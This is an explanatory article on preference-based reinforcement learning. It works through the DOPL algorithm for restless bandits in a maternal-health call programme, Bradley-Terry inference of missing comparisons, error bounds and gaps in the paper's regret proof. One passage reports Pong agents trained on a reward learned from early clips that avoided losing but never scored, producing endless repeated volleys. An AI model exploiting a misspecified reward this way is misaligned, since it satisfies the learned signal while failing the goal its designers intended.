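# Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Comparison Queries

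## Comparisons, rewards and rarely visited actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. In its standard form, the agent receives a number, the reward, after each step and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Someone has to write the rule that produces these numbers, and the rule is often arbitrary. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) cite a medical-treatment study that scored the death of a patient at −60. It is hard to justify −60 over −40 or −600, yet Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that small changes in the reward can lead to very different behaviour.

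Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces numerical rewards with comparisons in which a person, or some other judge, picks the better of two options. These comparisons take time to collect, and most of them involve actions the agent takes often. There may be none for an action it rarely takes, even though the agent relies on an estimate of that action's value when it decides to keep avoiding it.

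### A programme that cannot call everyone

ARMMAN, a non-governmental organisation, sends automated voice calls with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, but can reach only some of them on any one day. *DOPL* (Xiong, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) uses this programme as a test case for a learning algorithm of the same name, short for direct online preference learning. The paper groups the women by engagement: low if they listen to less than 5% of the calls' content, middle if they listen to between 5% and 50%, and high if they listen to more than 50%.

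A state is a situation the agent can be in, here a particular mother at her present level of engagement. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here calling her today or not calling. A state and an action together form a state-action pair, such as "mother A, low engagement, call". With 100 mothers, three levels and two actions, there are 600 such pairs. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, here within the daily limit on calls. After each action the state may change, with a probability that depends on whether the mother got a call. A trajectory is the sequence of state-action pairs from one run, such as one mother's record over a month.

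Each state-action pair has a reward, and the total reward of a trajectory is the sum over its steps. A good policy must therefore account for later rewards as well as today's. Calling a mother who already listens to everything may earn more today than calling one who is about to drop out, but less over the year. Xiong and colleagues set the reward of not calling to zero, which leaves 300 unknown rewards in the example.

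In the preference-based version, the agent never sees these rewards. Wirth and colleagues describe the setting as an ordinary decision process with the reward replaced by the probability that the judge prefers one trajectory to another, for any two trajectories. It is a probability because judges make mistakes and may contradict themselves.

### What a query can ask

A comparison query is one question put to the judge, and it comes in three forms. One form holds the state fixed and varies the action, such as whether it is better to call or to wait with this mother at this level. Fürnkranz and colleagues obtain such preferences by simulation. They start in the chosen state, take one of the actions and then follow the current policy. They repeat this with the other action and compare the two trajectories. Their preferred action is the one with the better consequences, which need not be the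 one with the higher immediate reward.

A query can also compare two state-action pairs from different states, such as a call to mother A at low engagement and a call to mother B at high engagement. This form suits the health programme, where staff can rank the mothers they reached without measuring anyone's engagement exactly.

The judge can also compare two trajectories, or segments of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. When they tried single frames on the robotics tasks, they found they would need many more comparisons to get the same results, since a viewer needs a moment to work out what is going on. However, a preference between clips concerns a sum of rewards and does not reveal which step led to the preference. If the agent can construct the trajectories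 itself, it can make them differ in a single state-action pair, so that the comparison is about that pair alone.

Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework in 2012. They started with preferences between trajectories, allowed some pairs to be incomparable, and used these preferences to order policies and then actions. Their algorithm learned to rank all the actions available in a state, whereas earlier methods of the same family learned only to pick the best one. Five years later, Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, on simulated robots and Atari games, with people judging less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On Atari, the results with 5,500 answers were more mixed. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips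 without a reward function, using 900 answers given in under an hour. The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, has since been used mainly to train large language models, according to the lecture slides *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*.

### From answers to reward differences

To get from answers back to rewards, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce answers. Nearly all the work in this field uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(i) and r(j) for the rewards of options i and j. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability p that the judge prefers i as

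p = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the reward difference. Suppose a call to mother A has reward 0.8 and a call to mother B has reward 0.3. The difference is 0.5, so the judge picks A with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62.

Taking the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), reverses this step. Here ln(0.622 / 0.378) is about 0.5, the original reward difference. The exact preference probability therefore determines the exact reward difference.

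Nobody can recover the level of the rewards from comparisons. Adding 10 to both rewards gives 10.8 and 10.3, and the preference probability is still 0.62. This ambiguity is harmless in the health programme because the number of calls a day is fixed, so adding a constant to the reward of every call raises every policy's total by the same amount. It is not harmless where a run can end early, since a positive constant would then reward the agent for prolonging the run. The usual remedy is to choose one reference pair and measure all other rewards against its reward. Xiong and colleagues write each reward as the unknown reward of the reference pair plus the log-odds of being preferred to it, and then leave the unknown reward out of the optimisation.

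The scale of the rewards, however, can be estimated because the judge is inconsistent. A judge who always picked the better option would give the same answers if all rewards doubled. Under the Bradley-Terry model, doubling the rewards raises the probability of picking the better option in the example from 0.62 to 0.73, so how often the judge picks the worse option indicates the size of the gap in reward.

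Estimating that frequency takes many answers, though. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the reward range R is 1, every preference probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even when the best option is compared with the worst, the judge picks the worst more than a quarter of the time. If the judge answers the query about mothers A and B 100 times, the share of answers for A will typically differ from 0.62 by about 0.05. The estimated reward difference is then 0.5, give or take 0.2.

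### Why some pairs go without comparisons

People can compare only a small fraction of an agent's experience. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps. Each query showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 queries covered at most 275,000 steps, about half of one per cent of the run. Ordinary users may not be willing to answer even that many. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* describes the 500 or more answers that deep methods need as unrealistic, and adds that most research has used simulated users.

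Comparisons are spread unevenly across actions because a judge can compare only what the agent has done or what someone can stage. A tight budget alone would reduce them evenly. Staging is easy in a simulator, but a health programme can't move a mother to low engagement to ask about her. Under the rules that Xiong and colleagues set, only mothers who got a call that day can enter a comparison. If the first few answers happen to go against mother A, the policy stops calling her, so she enters no further comparisons that could correct her low estimate.

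Rare pairs affect the estimate against a reference pair most, because both pairs have to occur on the same day. If "mother A, low engagement, call" and the reference pair each occur on one day in 20, independently of each other, they occur together on one day in 400, less than once a year. Getting 100 answers would take more than a century. Xiong and colleagues call this the key limitation of estimating each preference from its own direct comparisons.

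In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the answers at the beginning of training instead of throughout. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not contained, where the learned reward was wrong. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. This is only one kind of failure, in simulated tasks with simulated answers, but any reward learned from one set of situations may be wrong in others.

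There are, however, far fewer unknown rewards than possible comparisons. Among n options there are n(n−1)/2 possible comparisons, which is 44,850 for the 300 calls in the example. No programme could ask all of them even once, let alone 100 times each. But if the reward of the reference pair is fixed at zero, only n−1 reward differences remain to be learned, here 299. If the model holds, these determine all 44,850 probabilities, so most comparisons are redundant and a missing one can in principle be worked out from comparisons that involve other options. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) derives the count of n−1, for each time step of the task, for an idealised judge who reports the exact probability. Real judges only say which option they prefer, so each query needs repeating and 299 answers would not be enough.

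### Two costs and two aims

Two measures describe how much data an algorithm needs to learn from comparisons. Query complexity is the number of comparison queries needed to reach a stated accuracy, and sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment needed, whether or not anyone judges them. An algorithm can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Drago and colleagues minimise queries and assume that the agent can freely construct any trajectory, which they list as a limitation. This assumption leaves out the time needed to reach a rarely visited state-action pair, which may be longer than the time needed to ask about it.

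Whether computing or labour costs more depends on the application. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25 and the labour for 5,000 answers about $36 at the US minimum wage. Those are 2017 prices for a game that a computer can play day and night. In the health programme, one round of interaction takes a day, and more computing can't shorten it.

Accuracy can also mean different things, depending on the aim. Often the aim is a good policy, and then the learned reward has to be right only along the paths such a policy takes and may be badly wrong elsewhere. Another aim is to know the reward over all state-action pairs, which Drago and colleagues call compatible reward identification. They acknowledge that this generally takes more queries.

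Learning the reward everywhere is worth the extra effort when the reward will be used outside the conditions in which the agent learned it. If the health programme doubles its capacity, it will start calling mothers about whom the old policy gathered hardly any answers. A second agent that can also send a nurse may regularly reach states that the first one hardly saw. A safety reviewer wants to know how the learned reward rates harmful actions that the agent has not yet taken. Drago and colleagues give transfer, safety and interpretability as their reasons for wanting to learn the reward everywhere. Their simulations test the learned reward only in the environment where the agent learned it, so the case for transfer rests on argument and on earlier research into inferring rewards from demonstrated behaviour.

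Rarely visited pairs matter even when the only aim is a good policy. To leave mother A off today's list, the programme has to know that a call to her is worth less than the calls it makes instead. A reliable upper limit on her reward is enough for this, even if the exact reward is unknown. Without any comparisons, the programme has no such limit, and it cannot tell from its records whether nobody calls a mother because calls do her little good or because nobody has tried.

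## Inferring a missing preference through a third option

DOPL, the algorithm tested on the health programme, is designed for restless bandits, a class of problems that Peter Whittle introduced in 1988. At each step, an agent activates B of N separate processes, called arms. The problems are called restless because the state of every arm keeps changing, whether or not the agent activates it. In the health programme, each mother is an arm, and B is the number of calls the programme can make in a day. Xiong and colleagues presented DOPL at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. To their knowledge, nobody had previously studied restless bandits with an agent that sees only comparisons.

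For every state-action pair, DOPL needs the probability that the judge prefers it to the reference pair. When there are too few direct comparisons to estimate this probability, DOPL computes it from comparisons that involve a third pair.

### The formula

Write F(a, b) for the probability that the judge prefers option a to option b. Suppose nobody has compared options j1 and j2, but the judge has compared both with a third option, j. This gives two known probabilities, x = F(j, j1) and y = F(j, j2). Under the Bradley-Terry model,

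x / (1 − x) = exp(r(j)) / exp(r(j1)), so exp(r(j1)) = exp(r(j)) · (1 − x)/x.

In the same way, exp(r(j2)) = exp(r(j)) · (1 − y)/y. The missing probability is exp(r(j1)) / (exp(r(j1)) + exp(r(j2))). When the two expressions go into it, exp(r(j)) cancels, and multiplying top and bottom by xy leaves

F(j1, j2) = (1 − x)y / [(1 − x)y + (1 − y)x].

The same step is a subtraction in log-odds. The log-odds of y are r(j) − r(j2) and the log-odds of x are r(j) − r(j1), so subtracting the log-odds of x from those of y gives r(j1) − r(j2). The third option's reward, r(j), cancels, so any third option works if x and y are exact.

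Xiong and colleagues illustrate their preference matrix with two arms of two states each, which makes four options. The first option is preferable to the second with probability 0.30, to the third with 0.33 and to the fourth with 0.24. With x = 0.30 and y = 0.33, the formula gives the probability of preferring the second option to the third:

(0.70 × 0.33) / (0.70 × 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30) = 0.231 / 0.432, or about 0.53.

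The matrix has 0.54. For the second option against the fourth the formula gives 0.42, where the matrix has 0.43, and for the third against the fourth both have 0.39. Rounding of the inputs to two decimals accounts for the gaps. So three comparisons with the first option determine the other three. (The 0.24 doesn't quite fit the paper's own assumptions: it implies a reward difference of about 1.15, while all rewards are supposed to lie between 0 and 1.)

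### How large the error can get

In practice, x and y are estimated by averaging a limited number of answers. Suppose the estimate of x is off by at most δ1 and the estimate of y by at most δ2. How far off can the inferred preference be?

Call the inferred preference p. A small error in y shifts the log-odds of y by that error divided by y(1 − y), because this is how steeply ln(y/(1 − y)) rises. The log-odds of p shift by the same amount. Turning them back into a probability multiplies the shift by p(1 − p). An error in y therefore reaches p multiplied by

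p(1 − p) / (y(1 − y)),

and an error in x reaches it multiplied by p(1 − p) / (x(1 − x)), with the opposite sign. The numerator is never more than 1/4, which it reaches when p is one half, that is, when x = y. The denominator is smallest when y is as close to 0 or 1 as the rewards allow. If no two rewards differ by more than R, then y lies between 1/(1 + e^R) and e^R/(1 + e^R), and at either end y(1 − y) equals 1/(4 cosh²(R/2)), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The largest possible multiplier is therefore

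L = cosh²(R/2).

Changing one input adds an error of at most Lδ1, and then changing the other adds at most Lδ2, so the inferred preference is off by at most L(δ1 + δ2).

Xiong and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form numerically, with L = 1.3. They can treat L as a constant only because they fix the rewards between 0 and 1. The exact value for R = 1 is about 1.27, and L grows roughly as e^R/4 once R is large.

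| Reward range R | Lowest and highest preference probability | L | Error bound if both inputs are within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 1.27 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.007 and 0.993 | 37.6 | 3.8 |

At R = 5 the bound is useless, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. These are worst cases, which arise when the third option is far better or far worse than both of the others. If all three are about equally good, the multiplier is close to 1 whatever the range. A good third option therefore has a reward close to those of the other two, and the judge has compared it with them often.

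Even for R = 1, the bound is wide relative to the preference differences being measured. In the matrix example, if the inferred preference is 0.53 with an error of up to 0.13, the true preference could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.66, so the second option could be better or worse than the third. DOPL sets its error margins with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 already requires about 740 answers. To show that the second option is better, the inferred preference would have to be accurate to within 0.035, which takes about 10,000 answers for each of the two comparisons. Comparing the two options directly would take about 1,500.

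The bound is larger than the typical error because it covers the case where both estimates are as wrong as they can be and their errors add up. Errors from separate sets of answers partly cancel. With equal numbers of answers in every comparison, the typical error of the inferred preference in this example is about one and a half times that of a direct estimate. Inference is therefore useful when nobody can ask for a direct comparison, which would be more accurate. Chaining comparisons through two or more intermediate options adds further error.

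The bound also fails if the estimates fall outside the allowed interval, as raw averages often do. If the judge has compared j with j1 twice and picked j1 both times, the estimate of x is 0, and the formula returns 1 for any y above 0. If x and y are both 0, the formula divides zero by zero. At x = y = 0.1 the multiplier is already 2.8. Clipping every average to the interval from 0.27 to 0.73 before using it fixes this, and it can't increase the error, since the true probability lies in that interval. Xiong and colleagues apply the constant 1.3 to unclipped averages in their proof, and their pseudocode has no clipping step.

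All of this assumes the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the inferred preference will stay wrong even with more answers.

### From comparisons to a policy

DOPL works in episodes of H steps and keeps its policy fixed within each episode. At every step, it activates B arms and has the judge compare some of them, two at a time. For any two pairs, it records how many times they have been compared and how many times the first one won. The first one's win rate is the direct estimate of the preference, and its error margin shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

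At the end of the episode, DOPL chooses a third option from the pairs that the judge has compared with the reference, picking the pair whose direct estimate has the smallest margin. It uses this pair to infer the preference of every other pair over the reference. It then has a direct estimate and an inferred estimate for each pair, and keeps the one with the smaller margin.

If both comparisons with the third option have the same number of answers, the inferred margin is smaller than the direct one only when that number is more than about seven times the number of direct answers. For rare pairs, it can be much more than seven times. For example, the call to mother A at low engagement and the reference pair each occur on one day in 20, but together on only one in 400. If the programme calls mother C every day and she is always highly engaged, each of the two rare pairs can be compared with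 hers on one day in 20. If the judge makes the comparison each time, collecting 100 answers of each indirect kind takes five and a half years, while 100 direct answers would take more than a century. At any point there are 20 times as many indirect answers of each kind as direct ones, and the inferred margin is a little under 60% of the direct margin.

This inference works only if the third option has been compared with both of the others, but DOPL's selection rule considers only comparisons with the reference. It picks the arm-state pair whose preference against the reference is best known and uses it as the third option for all the other pairs, including those that have never been active on the same day as it. Choosing a third option separately for each pair, to minimize the sum of the two error margins, would give tighter bounds from the same answers. Xiong and colleagues allow the reference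 to be any arm in any state, as long as it stays the same throughout, but if it rarely occurs, every direct estimate will be poor.

Next, DOPL adds the margin to the estimate. The overestimate is deliberate. It gives a high value to a pair about which little is known, so the agent is more likely to try it. This solves the problem of mother A, whom the programme stopped calling after a few unlucky answers. Her margin stays wide, so her estimate stays high and she eventually gets another call. Inference can make some of these calls unnecessary, because when indirect comparisons already show that a pair is worth little, its margin is narrow and the agent has less reason to try it again.

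The bonus needs a cap. An estimate of 0.6 plus a bonus of 0.5, for example, is 1.1, which isn't a probability and has no log-odds. With the settings of the maternal-health simulation described below, the margin late in the run exceeds 0.46, the full width of the allowed interval, until a pair has about 70 comparisons. Again, the pseudocode has no cap, although any working implementation must include something similar.

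DOPL converts the raised estimates into log-odds, which stand in for the rewards, and uses them in a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The unknowns are shares of time, such as the share of days on which mother A is at low engagement and gets a call. Solving the program gives the shares that bring the most reward while meeting three conditions that apply to any real schedule: each arm's shares add up to one, an arm enters each state as often as it leaves it, and the agent activates at most B arms on average. The program can also select each transition probability from a range around the observed frequency, so the estimates are optimistic for transitions as well as rewards.

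The condition on B holds only on average because enforcing the limit at every step would make the problem computationally intractable. To get a schedule that respects the limit at every step, DOPL computes an index for each arm in its current state. The index is the fraction of the arm's time in that state during which it is active in the program's solution. The agent ranks the arms by this index and activates the top B.

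The method works only if the reward of the reference pair, which no comparison can reveal, drops out of the linear program. It does in the version Xiong and colleagues published, because their objective counts the reward of every arm's state, whether or not the arm is active, and so includes the unknown reward exactly N times under any policy. However, this objective does not match their assumption that passive arms yield no reward. If the objective counted only active arms, the unknown reward would drop out only if the program had to activate exactly B arms on average, instead of at most B.

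### Fewer queries at each step

With B active arms, there are B(B − 1)/2 possible comparisons at each step. Xiong and colleagues claim that, with inference, only B − 1 are needed. In their example with four active arms, the judge compares the first arm with each of the other three, and the formula gives the remaining three preferences.

The paper's pseudocode, however, draws the B − 1 comparisons at random, while the main text has the agent observe all of them. With four arms, there are 20 ways to pick three of the six comparisons. In 4 of these, the three comparisons form a triangle and leave out the fourth arm, so nothing can be inferred about it from that step. In 12, they form a line, and the two arms at its ends are connected only through two intermediate arms, which the three-option formula can't handle in one application. In the remaining 4, one arm is compared with all the others,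 as in the example.

Random draws become less likely to connect all the active arms as B grows. With ten active arms and nine comparisons, only about 11% of the possible draws do so. The damage is limited because DOPL accumulates comparisons over many steps, so a connection missing from one step may appear in a later one. But two arms that are rarely active together may wait a long time for a comparison. With ten calls a day, a random draw includes any particular two of the active mothers with a probability of one in five, so the five and a half years in the example above become 27. Comparing one well-known arm with all the others, as in the four-arm example, would also take nine queries and would avoid this delay.

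### The regret theorem

Regret is the reward lost by acting on what the agent has learned so far instead of acting optimally. Since nobody can compute the optimal policy for a restless bandit of realistic size, Xiong and colleagues measure regret against the index policy that an agent would follow if it knew all rewards and transition probabilities. Their theorem puts the regret after T steps, with probability at least 1 − 2ε, at no more than the order of

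(c₁ + 2B/(1 − D)) · √(2NT|S| · ln(4|S||A|NT/ε)).

Here |S| is the number of states per arm and |A| is the number of actions, which is two. D lies between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly the effect of an arm's starting state fades. The constant c₁ is the largest value of 2/(F(1 − F)) over all preference probabilities F. It is exactly eight times L, so it also grows with the reward range, from about 10 for R = 1 to 44 for R = 3 and 300 for R = 5.

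The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't establish that regret grows like √T, apart from the logarithm. If regret does grow at that rate, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Algorithms that receive the actual rewards of a restless bandit achieve the same rate, so using comparisons instead would only increase the constant. That would be a strong result for an agent with so little information.

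The proof splits the regret into a part due to errors in the preferences and a part due to errors in the transition probabilities. In the first part, each pair contributes an error margin, which is the smaller of its direct and inferred margins. The proof replaces this with the direct margin, which is valid because the direct margin is at least as large. The rest of the proof therefore doesn't use inference and would be the same for an algorithm that never inferred anything.

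The direct margin depends on how many times the judge has compared the pair with the reference, but the next line of the proof replaces this number with the number of visits to the pair. A comparison with the reference requires both pairs to be active at the same step, so there can't be more comparisons than visits, and there are usually far fewer. A larger count gives a smaller margin, so the replacement can make the margin too small, whereas the proof needs an upper bound. In the example of two pairs that each occur on one day in 20, there are 200 visits to mother A's pair after 4,000 days but at most about 10 comparisons with the reference, so the margin in the proof is too small by a factor of about 4.5. The step would be valid if the judge compared every pair with the reference at each visit, but inference was introduced because such comparisons are infrequent.

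Inference might help repair the argument. If some third option were active at every step and the judge always compared it with everything else, the number of comparisons with it would equal the number of activations, and the inferred margin would shrink at roughly the rate the proof requires. This would mean adding to the theorem both an assumption about coverage (which comparisons the agent can count on collecting) and a rule that picks comparisons accordingly.

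The proof has other gaps. When it adds up the preference errors, it counts each episode as a single step, although an episode has H steps. The part about transition probabilities includes a term of 2BK/(1 − D), where K is the number of episodes, but the final bound omits it. If the episodes have a fixed length, K and therefore this term grow in proportion to T. In the maternal-health simulation, the term would come to at least 400,000, while ten active arms could earn at most 1,000,000 over the whole run. Making the episodes progressively longer would fix this, but the theorem doesn't require it.

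The theorem also has the wrong dependence on the number of arms, √N instead of N. Each arm is in some state at every step, so the sums in the supporting lemmas contribute a multiple of √T for every arm, and N arms give N√T. The proof gets √(NT) by treating a sum of square roots as the square root of a sum. With 20 arms, the difference is another factor of about 4.5.

So the theorem provides no evidence that inference reduces regret, and the √T rate lacks a valid proof, though it could still hold. The steep growth of c₁ with the reward range may also be avoidable. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives regret bounds without the corresponding constant for an agent that picks two options at a time under the Bradley-Terry model. Its setting is simpler, though, and has no restless arms.

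### Three simulations

Xiong and colleagues tested DOPL on three simulated problems. The first involves marketing a mobile app to ten users, who range from nearly lost to highly engaged. A message lifts a nearly lost user by two levels with probability 0.7, and without messages even the most engaged users stay at the top only half the time. The second involves patients who should sleep with a CPAP machine, which treats sleep apnoea by keeping the airway open. Ordinary patients mostly stick to the treatment without help. High-risk patients who have lapsed stay lapsed with probability 0.74 if left alone and 0.14 with support.

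The third simulation is modelled on the calls to mothers. It has 20 mothers in three groups that differ in how strongly they respond to calls. A call has an effect only when a mother is at the middle level of engagement. It then raises her to the top level with a probability between 0.45 and 0.95 in the most responsive group, and between 0.05 and 0.50 in the least responsive group.

| Simulation | Arms | Active at each step | States per arm | Steps in the run | Queries at B − 1 per step |
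|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App marketing | 10 | 4 | 4 | 400,000 | 1.2 million |
| CPAP therapy | 20 | 8 | 3 | 300,000 | 2.1 million |
| Maternal health | 20 | 10 | 3 | 100,000 | 0.9 million |

The experiments compare DOPL with an oracle that knows all rewards and transition probabilities, a policy that activates arms at random, and three algorithms that first estimate the rewards by maximum likelihood. These three find the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. One then solves the same kind of linear program as DOPL, and the other two use versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action from experience.

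In all three simulations, DOPL earned nearly as much as the oracle and more than every other competitor. Only DOPL's regret grew more slowly than the number of steps. Xiong and colleagues add that DOPL needs much less computation because it skips the maximum-likelihood step.

These results support the algorithm as a whole, but no run isolates the inference step by turning it off and leaving the rest of DOPL unchanged. The nearest comparison is with the maximum-likelihood algorithm that uses the linear program, but that algorithm also infers missing preferences. It fits one set of rewards to all the answers at once, so an answer about j and j1 also affects the estimated difference between j1 and j2, and this effect can pass through any number of intermediate options. DOPL infers through a single third option, which uses less of the data, so its advantage probably comes from something else.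 The obvious candidate is its exploration bonus, since the description of the maximum-likelihood algorithm doesn't mention one.

The simulations are also only a mild test for rare pairs, because the agent activates 40% or 50% of the arms at each step, whereas the paper is motivated by problems where B is much smaller than N. For the CPAP problem, the paper tracks the error of the estimated preferences during training, but it averages the error over the whole matrix, so a few badly estimated rare pairs would barely affect it.

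The method also uses many queries. At B − 1 queries per step, each run uses around a million answers or more, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with 700. The simulated judge answers for free, but a programme with one round of calls a day would need 274 years to complete the 100,000 steps of the maternal-health run. Xiong and colleagues list as a limitation that learning from preferences takes more data than learning from rewards.

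### Since DOPL

No later work appears to have repaired the proof or tested the inference step separately. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) cites DOPL but is about convex optimisation, not restless bandits.

In other research on health programmes, the preferences concern the programme's aims, whereas DOPL's comparisons concern a question of fact, namely which of two mothers is more engaged. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) uses preferences to fine-tune a language model, which then writes the reward function of a restless bandit from plain-language instructions, such as which groups to prioritise. *VORTEX* (2025) also has a language model adjust the rewards, in a simulated programme with 800 mothers and 400 calls a round.

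ARMMAN has used restless bandits for years. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), which covers 2020 to 2025, describes SAHELI, a system that predicts how much each mother will listen and schedules calls by live staff accordingly. It reports that mothers' retention and health behaviour improved. SAHELI works from listening patterns, so at least this programme seems to have a numerical signal, and the case for replacing it with comparisons is weaker than the example suggests. Comparisons are more useful where no such record exists.

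Other theoretical work changes the form of the question. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025), the agent shows the judge two actions in each state it visits, and the choice of what to show can affect which state comes next. In *Combinatorial Reinforcement Learning with Preference Feedback* (Lee and Oh, 2025), the agent offers a set of items, and the user picks from it according to an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. One answer then gives information about several items, so a rarely offered item can be compared with all the others in the set.

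## How error accumulates across a network of comparisons

DOPL infers a preference between two options from a third that the judge has compared with both, but often no such option exists. Suppose the judge has made only three comparisons: a call to mother A with a call to mother B, B with C, and C with D. The judge has compared no single mother with both A and D, but we can still get the log-odds between A and D by adding the log-odds from the three comparisons. These are r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(D), and their sum is r(A) − r(D).

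A comparison graph has one node for each option and an edge between any two options that the judge has compared. Each edge has a number of answers, n, and a probability, p, that the judge prefers one option to the other. Every path between two options gives an estimate of the difference between their rewards.

### The error along a path

The share of answers in favour of one option has variance p(1 − p)/n. The log-odds rise with slope 1/(p(1 − p)), and a variance is multiplied by the square of the slope. The estimated log-odds of one edge therefore have a variance of about

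1 / (n·p(1 − p)).

The variance of the estimated difference across one edge is about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). With 100 answers and p near one half, this is 0.04, which gives a standard error (the typical size of the error) of 0.2. If all answers are independent, the errors on different edges are too, and the variance of the difference inferred along a path is about the sum of the edge variances. Four such edges give a variance of 0.16 and a standard error of 0.4, so a path four times as long doubles the typical error. The worst-case bound for a single third option adds the errors themselves instead of their variances, so extending it to four edges would quadruple the error.

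### Several paths at once

Two options often have more than one path between them. Suppose the judge has given 100 answers on each side of a triangle of mothers A, B and C. The direct comparison puts A ahead of B by 0.5. The detour puts A ahead of C by 0.4 and C ahead of B by 0.4, so A is ahead of B by 0.8. The detour has twice the variance of the direct edge, 0.08 against 0.04, so the best average gives it half the weight:

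(2/3) × 0.5 + (1/3) × 0.8 = 0.6.

The variance of this average is 1/(1/0.04 + 1/0.08), or about 0.027, so the standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.16. DOPL would use only the direct estimate of 0.5.

Electrical resistors combine by the same rules. If each edge is a resistor with resistance 1/(n·p(1 − p)), resistances add along a path, and for separate paths side by side their reciprocals add. Paths that share an edge also share its error, so averaging them as if they were independent would be wrong, but the electrical picture covers this case too. Send one unit of current into the network at option i and take it out at option j. The voltage difference between i and j is their effective resistance, and it equals the variance of the best combined estimate of r(i) − r(j). In matrix form it is

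(e_i − e_j)ᵀ L⁺ (e_i − e_j),

where e_i is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. L is the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edge weights n·p(1 − p). Its diagonal entries are the total weight of each option's edges, and its other entries are minus the weight of the edge between the two options. L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, which has no ordinary inverse because adding a constant to all rewards changes nothing.

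Maximum likelihood fits a single set of rewards to all the answers, so it uses all the paths at once without anyone having to list them or work out their weights. At those rewards, every option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Chen (2023) points out in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* that the effective resistance is also the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. Adding answers on any edge never raises this bound for any two options.

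### Five options and 400 answers

Suppose the programme can collect 400 answers comparing calls to five mothers. The calls are all about equally good, so every preference probability is near one half.

It could arrange the mothers in a chain and ask about the four neighbouring pairs, collecting 100 answers per pair. The standard error is 0.20 between neighbours and 0.40 from end to end. Or it could make one mother a hub and compare her with each of the other four, again with 100 answers per pair. Any two outer mothers are two edges apart, so the standard error between them is 0.28.

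It could also compare all ten pairs, with 40 answers each. Each edge then has a resistance of 0.1, so the 40 direct answers alone would give a standard error of 0.32. Each of the other three mothers adds a detour with a resistance of 0.2, which lowers the effective resistance to 1/(10 + 5 + 5 + 5) = 0.04 and the standard error between any two mothers to 0.20. More than half of the information about each pair comes from answers about other pairs.

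Inferring some comparisons from others cuts the number of distinct pairs to ask about from ten to four, the fewest that can connect five options, but it reduces accuracy when the number of answers is fixed. To compare its two most distant options as accurately as the all-pairs design does, the hub design would need 800 answers and the chain 1,600. The hub design is inefficient because one option appears in every comparison, taking up half of all the places in the queries.

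The gap between chain and hub widens with the number of options. For N options and M answers, the variance of the estimated difference between the two most distant options is 4(N − 1)²/M in a chain, 8(N − 1)/M in a hub and 4(N − 1)/M with all pairs compared equally. With the health programme's 300 calls, reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes about 8.9 million answers in a chain, 60,000 in a hub and 30,000 with all pairs. Because 30,000 answers can't cover all 44,850 possible pairs, the programme could instead ask once about each of 30,000 randomly chosen pairs, with about the same accuracy.

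If only two of the mothers matter to the programme, it is best to compare them directly. Collecting all 400 answers on that pair gives a standard error of 0.10.

### When rewards lie far apart

The ranking of these designs changes if the rewards differ a lot. An answer carries the most information when the judge is equally likely to pick either option, and very little when one option wins nearly every time. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to below 0.02 at p = 0.98.

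Suppose the five rewards are evenly spaced, the chain links the options in order of reward, and the hub is the middle option. The table gives the standard error of the reward difference between the best and worst options, again with 400 answers.

| Gap between neighbouring rewards | Chain | Hub in the middle | All ten pairs | Best and worst only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
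| 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 0.77 | 2.7 |

At a gap of 2, the chain is the most accurate method and the direct comparison is the least accurate, reversing their earlier order. The best option then beats the worst with probability 0.9997, so in about seven runs out of eight the judge would pick it all 400 times, and the answers would set no upper limit on the difference between the two options. The chain splits that difference into four steps, and at each step the judge picks the worse option about one time in eight.

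The hub becomes worse than the chain when neighbouring rewards differ by more than 1.06, which means the judge prefers the better of two neighbours with a probability above 0.74. The rewards of the five options then span more than 4.2. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Xiong and colleagues assume, the hub remains better than the chain.

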